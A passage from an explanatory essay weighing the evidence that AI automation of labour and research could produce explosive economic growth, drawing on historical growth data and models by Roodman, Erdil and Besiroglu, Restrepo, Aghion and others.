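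Some economists think that even steady percentage growth is too optimistic an assumption. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. This pattern doesn't rule out accelerations, however. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

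Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In the standard growth model, developed by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan in the 1950s, growth settles at a constant rate because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If richer societies can invest more in technology, constant growth almost never occurs in the model. The growth theorist Charles Jones has proposed steady population growth as the underlying cause of steady economic growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. Roodman therefore thinks the steady period could be a pause of a century or so in a much longer acceleration.

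This is a fair point about theory, but it is weak evidence that the pause will end, because nobody can tell what would change the growth rate without knowing why it has been steady.

Kremer's model offers a more specific reason to doubt the extrapolation. For most of history, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. In rich countries, extra output no longer leads to more births. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore compatible with Kremer's explanation of the past, but the old curve won't continue unless something else turns output into more ideas. Whether AI could do that depends on how it works in the economy, which we can't learn from ancient population figures.

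### How much of the early record is guesswork?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened in the way Kremer described. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used before and found little sign of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. If anything, the most reliable series were slightly inconsistent with it.

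Having several datasets adds little independent evidence, because they share sources. Kremer relied on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong (1998) built a world output series from Kremer's population figures.

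Output estimates require further assumptions. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. To fill gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average world income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although he acknowledges that Europeans probably became richer after the Black Death.

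An error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration from the early record. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth would have slowed. An error of that size is plausible for the first century.

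Roodman tested how errors in the data affect his result by raising all his output figures, and then lowering them all, by an amount that was largest for the earliest dates. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But each test shifts every early figure in the same direction, whereas Garfinkel is concerned that the figures are wrong in different directions and that their apparent pattern comes partly from the people who compiled them.

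A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that this changes little because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. Discarding the earlier figures also removes some evidence against a smooth acceleration curve, since they show slower growth than the curve predicts. The commenter is right that poor data can't disprove the curve. But without the early data, the claim of a ten-thousand-year pattern depends mostly on the last five hundred years, which include the Industrial Revolution.

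### A curve or a series of jumps?

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a smooth curve does. Clark found that efficiency growth rose rapidly around 1800, which also looks more like a jump than a smooth curve.

Roodman's results support this view to some extent. He fitted his model only to data from before 1820 and used it to predict output in that year, and actual output was at the 95th percentile of his predictions. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included the earlier surge. Since 1990 output has been unusually low compared with the predictions. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend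 in a graph of output against doubling time, but describes its own analysis as very crude. Roodman's more careful test suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break from the earlier trend.

In reply to Garfinkel, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that if growth has moved abruptly to a faster mode before, it could do so again. The economist Robin Hanson had already tried to work out how fast the next mode would be. His 1998 paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, revised in 2000, described two million years of world output as a combination of three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubled at regular intervals. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred.

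*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short message announcing the work, put the doubling time of the industrial mode at 15 years. With each mode growing a hundred times faster than the one before, that implies doubling times of very roughly 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 years for hunting. Another hundredfold step would cut the doubling time to about eight weeks.

Hanson's estimates of the doubling time in the next growth mode varied widely. The 1998 message gave a range of one month to four years, while the revised paper suggested "roughly two weeks or less". If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67 millionfold in a year. These estimates are based on only two transitions, the start of farming and the start of industry, and Cold Takes concedes that there is no strong reason to expect a third to resemble them.

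The timing is just as uncertain. If jumps happen at random, two in ten thousand years imply about a 2% chance of another in any given century. Hanson's model makes another jump seem much closer because it measures the length of a growth mode by how much output has grown. World output in 2019 was about 100 times its level in 1820, so another one or two doublings would bring it to "a few hundred" times that level. Two jumps are too few to show whether years or output growth is the better measure.

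### How large would a comparable jump be?

Suppose the Industrial Revolution was a jump in growth and AI causes another of the same size. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (July 2026), the economist Matt Clancy examines what "the same size" would mean. He begins with British GDP per person, which grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, roughly a 15-fold acceleration. People who take explosive growth seriously often argue that nobody in the 1700s would have believed a forecast of that acceleration either, so disbelief about growth of 20% a year today shouldn't count for much.

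Clancy replies that a forecast of tenfold faster growth would have been less strange in 1700 than it is today. Ten times the old British average is only 0.7% a year, which a good harvest could easily produce. He finds that years with at least ten times average growth were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Today, years with growth at ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer. A Briton in 1700 had lived through many years of 1% growth, but had never seen it continue decade after decade. Hardly anyone today has experienced even one year of 20% growth.

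Clancy then compares the lasting rise in British growth, 0.95 percentage points, with the standard deviation of annual growth, which shows how far a typical year is from the average. For a rise of the same number of standard deviations, growth in today's frontier economies would have to reach about 2.8% a year.

Other ways of measuring the British acceleration give very different answers. The table applies them to an economy whose per-person growth is now 2% a year. The eighteenth-century comparison uses Crafts and Mills's estimates of 0.27% growth before 1822 and 1.03% after.

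| Measure of the British acceleration | Size | Equivalent growth today |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to growth in 1252–1652 | 15 times | about 30% |
| Ratio to growth in 1707–1822 | 3.8 times | about 8% |
| Rise since 1252–1652 in percentage points | 0.95 points | about 3% |
| Rise relative to annual variation (Clancy) | same number of standard deviations | about 2.8% |

The 15-fold ratio is a poor measure because the starting rate is so close to zero. Revising medieval growth by a few hundredths of a percentage point, well within the uncertainty of the data, could double or halve the ratio. So it gives very little support to forecasts of 20% or 30% growth.

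Clancy's measure has a different weakness. Annual growth in a farming economy varied mostly because of harvests, disease and war, which had little to do with how fast technology could improve. If English weather had been more stable, the same Industrial Revolution would count as a larger acceleration by this measure, and the modern equivalent would be higher than 2.8%.

Errors in the historical estimates can make growth look more variable than it was. If the true variation was half of what the data show, the equivalent rise today would double from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, and growth would be 3.6%, still far below 20%.

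Averaging growth over decades would remove much of the effect of harvests, but it would also reduce the variation in modern growth. The averaging would change the answer only if good and bad years cancelled out more completely in one period than in the other. They may have cancelled out more completely in pre-industrial Britain, since a bad harvest was often followed by a normal one. In that case the modern equivalent would again be somewhat higher.

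Annual variation is a reasonable measure of how surprising a growth rate would be to people at the time, which is enough to answer the argument about disbelief in the 1700s. It is a poor way to forecast AI's effect, because the variability of past growth doesn't limit what a new technology can do. Even economists who reject the most dramatic forecasts expect growth above Clancy's figure. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Their figure is for total GDP, so population growth accounts for a small part of the difference.

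## How could replacing human labour with AI speed up growth?

Investment can give an economy more machines but not more workers. Most models in which AI causes explosive growth start from this difference. If AI systems and robots could do people's work, an economy could use extra output to add workers, as it did in Kremer's account of the distant past, without waiting twenty years for them to grow up.

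### Why more machines are not enough today

The equation for output in the Malthusian model also suits a modern economy if capital takes the place of land:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y, A and L are still output, productivity and labour. K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), and its exponent a is typically 0.35. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.35, or 1.27. Another doubling adds another 27%, so four times the capital produces only 62% more output. Each new machine adds less than the last because there are fewer people per machine.

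But wear and tear grows in proportion to capital. Four times as many machines need four times as many replacements, and the economy produces only 62% more output to pay for them. Eventually all saving goes on replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless technology improves. Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that rich countries have kept growing because technology has made labour more productive.

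Now suppose that an AI system, with a robot where necessary, can do anything a worker can. L then includes people and AI workers, and firms can increase it by buying more AI. If capital and labour both double, output rises by a factor of 2^0.35 × 2^0.65 = 2. Each further doubling of both inputs doubles output again, even if nobody invents anything.

### What the growth rate depends on

Once machines do all the work, AI workers are just another kind of capital, and output is proportional to the total. Let v be the yearly output from each unit of capital, s the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and d the share of capital that wears out each year (depreciation). Capital then grows by s × Y − d × K a year. Dividing by K gives

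growth rate = s × v − d

The US capital stock is worth close to three years of output, so v, the annual output per unit of capital, is about one third. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, growth would be 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. That is the world economy's normal rate, so replacing every worker does not by itself make growth explosive.

If a year's output were instead worth twice the capital stock, and 10% of capital wore out each year, growth would be 0.25 × 2 − 0.10, or 40%. The economy would double about every two years.

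Extra saving can't make up for a low v. With v at one third and 5% depreciation, growth would be only 28% even if people saved their entire income. To reach 30% with 25% saving and 10% depreciation, v has to be at least 1.6, nearly five times its present level. Robots, chips and buildings that cost £100,000 would then have to produce £160,000 a year. Explosive growth therefore requires AI workers and robots that are very cheap relative to what they produce.

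Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which robots can build more robots without human labour, but producing consumer goods still requires it. Consumption then grows more slowly than the capital stock. If capital grows by 40% a year and its exponent in the production function for consumer goods is 0.35, consumption grows by about 12% a year.

### How cheap would an AI worker have to be?

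Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, calculated a price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an equation like the one above, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and figures for the American workforce and capital stock. Technology stays the same, and investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

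cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They base their cost estimate on the human brain, which may perform about 10^15 calculations per second. That much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. Many Western countries have saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

This result leaves out depreciation, although Erdil and Besiroglu assume that chips last only three years. They acknowledge that depreciation of about 30% a year would double the required saving rate. The table shows what their formula gives for other costs.

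| Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth, no depreciation | With 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% | 18% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 40% |
| $50,000 | 46% | 93% |
| $150,000 | 100% | impossible |

The true cost could be anywhere in this table or outside it. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would put the cost at $150,000. That would be the bottom of the range Restrepo cites, which is 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second. But the price of a given amount of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. If that has continued since 2023, all these costs have fallen by more than half. AI may also need less computing than a brain to do the same job, and developers can copy a trained system as often as they like. On the other hand, a rush to buy chips would raise their price, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

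The $15,000 cost per AI worker doesn't include robots either. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, the total cost would be $115,000 and the required saving rate 83%, even without depreciation. A robot that ran day and night would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, which would cut the cost per human worker replaced to about $27,000 and the saving rate to about 30%. Many jobs don't need a robot. But a welding robot can't do most of the jobs that need one, and nobody knows what a machine that could do them would cost.

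Trammell and Korinek argue that machines that can replace human workers will eventually pay for themselves if anyone can build them at any price, because rising wages make human labour more expensive. Suppose a robot costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace. If wages grow by 2% a year and the robot's price stays the same, the two costs become equal after 116 years. If the robot also gets 10% cheaper every year, this takes 18 years. The argument is a good reason to expect full automation at some point if it is technically possible, but it is little help in predicting whether that will happen soon.

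### New ideas and one-off surges

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three possible drivers of explosive growth, including cheap AI workers. They find another driver most convincing, which is that AI could also produce new ideas. Doubling all the workers and machines doubles output even with existing knowledge. If some of the new workers do research, output more than doubles, and the extra output can be invested in a still larger expansion. The growth rate then keeps rising, as in Roodman's curve.

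Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but in this model growth would still accelerate unless research became much harder. Using an existing estimate of how quickly research returns diminish, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling all physical inputs raises output by more than about 60%.

Their third driver is a level effect, a one-time rise in output that is large and fast enough to count as explosive growth while it lasts. In one of their examples, people still do a tenth of all tasks and output rises a hundredfold. If that rise takes less than about 17 years, output grows by more than 30% a year on average.

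Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments. The hundredfold rise assumes practically unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. The rise also depends on how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest, which a later section examines.

### Nine objections and their combined weight

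Erdil and Besiroglu then assess nine reasons explosive growth might not happen even with AI that can replace most workers. They judge each "unlikely" (a 10–33% chance) or "very unlikely" (1–10%) to prevent it.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for lasting worldwide limits | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold | 10–33% |
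| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks that machines take over add the most output | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | 10–33% |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small | 10–33% |
| Research proves too hard | Cheap AI workers could be enough without it | 1–10% |
| People prefer human services | Output could still rise about eightfold | 1–10% |
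| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | Those limits are far away | 1–10% |

The reply about electricity and computers is a good one, because neither turned labour into something investors could buy more of. The evidence on regulation is weaker. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, yet failed to stop its new industrial technology from spreading abroad. But England wanted to use the machines at home. A government that distrusts AI could ban it from its own hospitals and courts, which is much easier than stopping smuggling.

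Each of the nine objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself, but if they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be between 43% and 91%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several obstacles at once. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century to be "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives in that time.

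The paper is less consistent about whether these odds assume that AGI arrives. Its introduction gives even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, and Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even without mentioning the condition. The conditional and unconditional odds can be equal only if AGI is almost certain to arrive. If the chance of AGI is 70%, even odds given AGI mean a 35% chance of explosive growth overall, plus any chance of it happening without AGI.

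The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that the mathematics is a "knife edge". Once machines do all the work, output is proportional to capital only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. With any lower exponent, returns diminish and growth from investment alone eventually dies away.

That is correct, but how soon it matters depends on the exponent. In the economy that starts out growing by 40% a year, capital would still be growing by about 25% a year after a thousandfold increase if the exponent were 0.95, but by only about 3% if it were 0.8.

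Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If resources are the only input that investment can't expand, this suggests an exponent near 0.95 for the other inputs. In their version of the model, output growth eventually settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, up from 1.5 times before automation. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year.

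Another question in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay is who would buy all the output. With a saving rate of 25%, people consume three quarters of what the economy produces, so their spending would have to grow as fast as the economy. For the early years, Erdil and Besiroglu reasonably answer that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times without any new products. In the essay's view, growth would speed up and the change could be "quite dramatic", but growth probably couldn't stay at 30%.

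### What GATE adds

Erdil and Besiroglu mostly assume that AI can already replace workers. Epoch AI later built a model of how investment might make that possible. In the model, spending on chips and research increases computing power, which allows AI to take over more tasks and to run more "digital workers". These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for treating hardware and software differently, since better chips improve only new computers while better software also improves existing ones.

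Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a model in which growth reaches 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year, while automation is under way. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks. Exceeding 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that AI companies keep only a small part of the benefits of their research, that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks, and that workers who lose their jobs never move to other work. Under these assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

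Some of GATE's results can already be checked, and they look badly wrong. Its default settings gave AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely. They suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, because GATE calculates what an ideal planner would spend rather than what companies do spend. That may explain part of the gap. But Epoch AI also acknowledges that the model lets AI replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment. The planner can therefore automate even plumbing just by buying chips, which makes very large chip purchases worthwhile.

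GATE also has omissions that make its growth too slow. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), technology outside AI doesn't improve in the model at all. Including such improvements would often make growth accelerate towards infinity, which the model can't handle. Its growth percentages are therefore poor forecasts that could be too high or too low. Its finding that growth rises well before AI can do every task is more useful, though even that depends on how easily other tasks can make up for those AI can't do.

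### Growth at the speed of computing power

Restrepo's model divides work into "bottleneck" work, which is essential for continued growth, and "supplementary" work, which isn't. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and delivering goods, while his examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts. He assumes that computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

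Under these assumptions, computers eventually take over all bottleneck work. For example, if AI did everything except deliver goods, the economy would produce more and more of everything else as computing power grew, and each additional delivery would become more valuable. Sooner or later it would be worth automating deliveries too, however much computing that took.

If all work is essential, output then becomes

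Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human work, and A is now the output from each unit of computing. Doubling Q raises output by 9% when Q is a tenth of H, and by 91% when Q is ten times H. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does research, output grows faster than computing power, but still at a steady rate.

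Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, because that would require an explosion in computing power. By "explosion" he means growth that keeps accelerating or output that becomes infinite. Growth of 30% a year is still possible in his model. He cites figures showing that the world's computing power increased a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year, and has grown faster since. Similarly, in an earlier model by Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the pace of improvement in computing.

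But past growth in computing may be a poor guide to the future. Computers were a small part of the economy, so their number could grow much faster than total output. Once they do most of the work, the economy has to pay for new ones out of what the existing ones produce, and the growth rate again depends on saving, cost and depreciation. Restrepo's model leaves this out because it takes the growth of computing power as given. For physical work, he reinterprets Q as a combination of computing and energy, and energy supply has never sustained growth close to 29% a year for decades.

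### Full replacement is an assumption

None of these models shows that AI will be able to replace all human labour. Restrepo explicitly assumes that it will, and adds that computers will be able to control whatever machines physical work requires. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) comes closer to deriving full automation. In that model, machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until the economy is fully automated and output becomes infinite at a finite date. But it still assumes that enough data and capital will let machines take over every task.

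Physical work is the main reason for doubt. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often much harder for computers than mathematics is. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds this difference into Restrepo's equations. In its example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, computers can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92.

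These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Bara's imaginary economy has only about half a million full-time workers, and the gap between the dates depends heavily on how fast computing grows. If computing grew by 50% a year, the gap would shrink from 80 years to 40. Better software could shrink it further, but the gap would be permanent if no amount of computing could automate some physical task.

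Trammell and Korinek, in their 2025 revision, describe rapid progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics, and the GATE paper makes the same distinction. The improvement in AI agents that Imas described in autumn 2026 is evidence that software can take over more computer-based work, but not that a robot can cheaply fix a pipe or care for a patient. Slow progress so far doesn't show that robots will stay behind, especially if AI helps to design them.

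Growth could still be very fast without robots that can do everything. In Bara's model, cognitive and physical work contribute equally to output. If computers did all the cognitive work and physical work stayed constant, computing power growing by 22% a year would raise output by about 10% a year. That is well short of explosive growth but several times the normal rate. The result assumes that plentiful cognitive work can partly make up for scarce physical work.

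## Could automated research make growth faster still?

Adding machines and AI workers raises output roughly in proportion to their number, while better technology raises how much each one produces. Automating research could therefore do more for growth than automating factories. Whether growth would keep accelerating depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Why growth needs more and more researchers

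A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but any number of factories can use its design at once. Economists therefore call ideas, such as this design or that of the better plough in Kremer's model, "nonrival". If an economy has twice as many workers and machines and its technology is also twice as good, output quadruples.

Economists describe research with an idea production function, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on the ideas already found. A simple version is

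growth rate of A = c × R ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is what each researcher contributes. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's model of ancient growth, β is zero, so the same number of people improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

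Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for four decades, but by the end keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes β about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, they put β at about 3, so doubling technology takes eight times the research effort.

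In the long run, technology grows 1/β times as fast as research effort. With β at 3, research effort has to grow by 6% a year to keep technology improving by 2% a year. If research effort stopped growing, technology's growth rate would halve after a further 26% improvement. Countries can't keep raising the share of their people who do research, and their populations are growing more slowly or shrinking.

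AI could supply the missing researchers. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI software threefold. Together, these trends increase the amount of AI work the world can run about tenfold a year. No human workforce has ever grown that fast, but much of the increase comes from hardware spending, which can't outgrow the economy forever.

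AI can also speed up research before it can do every research task. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider research in which every task is essential. If AI takes over some tasks and then stops advancing, it usually raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. But if AI takes over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, and research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, a constant number of researchers can put about 5% more people on each remaining task every year. Research then speeds up as if the number of researchers were growing by 5% a year.

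### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop and lists training data and computing power for experiments as possible limits on it.

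If A is the efficiency of AI software, R is now proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(1−β)

Progress accelerates even without more chips or people if β is below 1, because every improvement then raises the growth rate, and it slows if β is above 1. Economists use the term "return to research" for the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In this simple model the return is 1/β, so acceleration requires a return above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient.

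In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates a return of 1.07 for current AI and cites an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. The table shows what the simple model implies for each estimate if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | Return of 1.07 | Return of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain from doubling research effort | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
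| Time for the second doubling of efficiency | 11.5 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 8 months | 43 months |
| Time for all ten | 8.2 years | 20.6 years |

With a return of 1.07, each doubling takes less time than the last, and an endless series of them would take about 23 years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. As with Roodman's curve, something would stop it before then. A return just above the threshold speeds up growth only gradually, so AI would take eight years to become a thousand times as efficient, compared with ten years at a constant pace. With a return of 2, the whole endless series would take less than three and a half years.

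### When could output become infinite?

Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy, where growth also funds more machines. They distinguish growth that accelerates without limit from a singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date.

If technology keeps improving at a steady rate, automating the production of all goods only makes growth accelerate. In the earlier example, where machines do all the work and a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock, investment produces growth of about 3% a year. If technology improves by 2% a year, output per unit of capital doubles in 35 years, which would raise growth from investment to about 12% a year. After 70 years, it would be about 28%.

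Automating all research leads to a singularity if β is below 1. The threshold is the same as before, but the additional researchers are now machines bought with the economy's growing output.

A singularity is possible even without full automation if plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do in producing goods, and n their share of research tasks. If a 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by 1%, the condition is

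n ÷ (β × (1 − m)) > 1

If m, n and β are all one half, the left-hand side is 2, so the economy is well past the threshold. If β is 3, even fully automated research does not reach it unless machines also do more than two thirds of the work of producing goods. If the remaining human tasks are essential and nothing can make up for them, there is no singularity until machines can do them all.

Ideas might get harder to find because each generation has more to learn before reaching the frontier, or because the easy discoveries run out. Aghion and colleagues think AI could overcome the first problem, since it can absorb far more knowledge than a person, but it can't do much about the second. They compare this to fishing, where better fishermen don't change "what is in the pond". They also warn that if AI makes each invention obsolete almost at once, companies have little reason to pay for the parts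 of research that still need people.

The objection that the easiest ideas are found first is harder to answer than the objection that researchers need ever longer training. Past estimates of β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows, combine both causes, so nobody knows how much of the difficulty would remain for an AI researcher that doesn't need twenty years of education.

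### Automating software and chip research together

Improvements in one field often help research in another. Better chips make software research cheaper, for example, and better chips and software can both speed up work on medicines or materials. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of such fields. They add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

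They calculate that if AI automated 13% of tasks in every part of the economy, that would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods. Chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields, as Bloom's figures also indicate. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

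The 13% figure rests on the generous assumption that plentiful AI work can partly make up for any shortage of human work. Aghion and colleagues point out that, in an older model with the same assumption, past automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital owners' share of income. Neither changed much for most of the twentieth century, although machines took over a great deal of work.

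Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and call their result "a statement about possibility". They find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but just above the threshold, an explosion could take many decades. Their result about chips is probably the most useful, because it suggests that automating software research alone could miss the strongest part of the feedback loop. But chip research also needs laboratories and factories.

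### Has AI research reached the threshold?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to AI research, which makes the return to research about 1.

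For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which means each point must increase it by about 15%. The best available evidence suggests an increase of about 9%. As of February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in programming. Anthropic's best models then gained 16 points, and engineers at the company later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

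Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because the engineers were judging their own work. Programming is also only part of AI research, so a gain in programming raises total research effort by less.

The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and if research inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a true gain of twofold, or 4.4% per point, would not. The calculation is too sensitive to software efficiency growth and the size of the gain to rule out that AI research is already close to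 the threshold.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli objects to treating research as one quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could match an outstanding AI researcher. His model has two separate requirements. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task (capability), or people remain the bottleneck. It also has to do more work with the same computing power on tasks it can already do (efficiency), because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with too few AI researchers for each.

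Tadepalli measures capability with METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that AI completes 50% of the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that still needs people. After excluding the progress that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1. His return for efficiency is the 1.07 used earlier.

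Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree.

The estimates of efficiency growth that he combines differ widely. Falling prices for running AI models of a given quality suggest a return of about 1.4. However, a study that retrained older models found that most past efficiency gains came from changes that work better the more computing power a developer has. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale gives a return of about 0.1. This low figure deserves some weight because the question is what would happen with a fixed number of chips. But developers had little reason to look for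 improvements that work at a fixed scale while their computing power was growing quickly.

Tadepalli's result is consistent with the finding that AI progress is still below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI helps research now, when people still do much of it, while Tadepalli asks where current trends would eventually lead. His model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if both of his conditions hold. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which could make his estimates too low.

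### What AI research achieved in 2026

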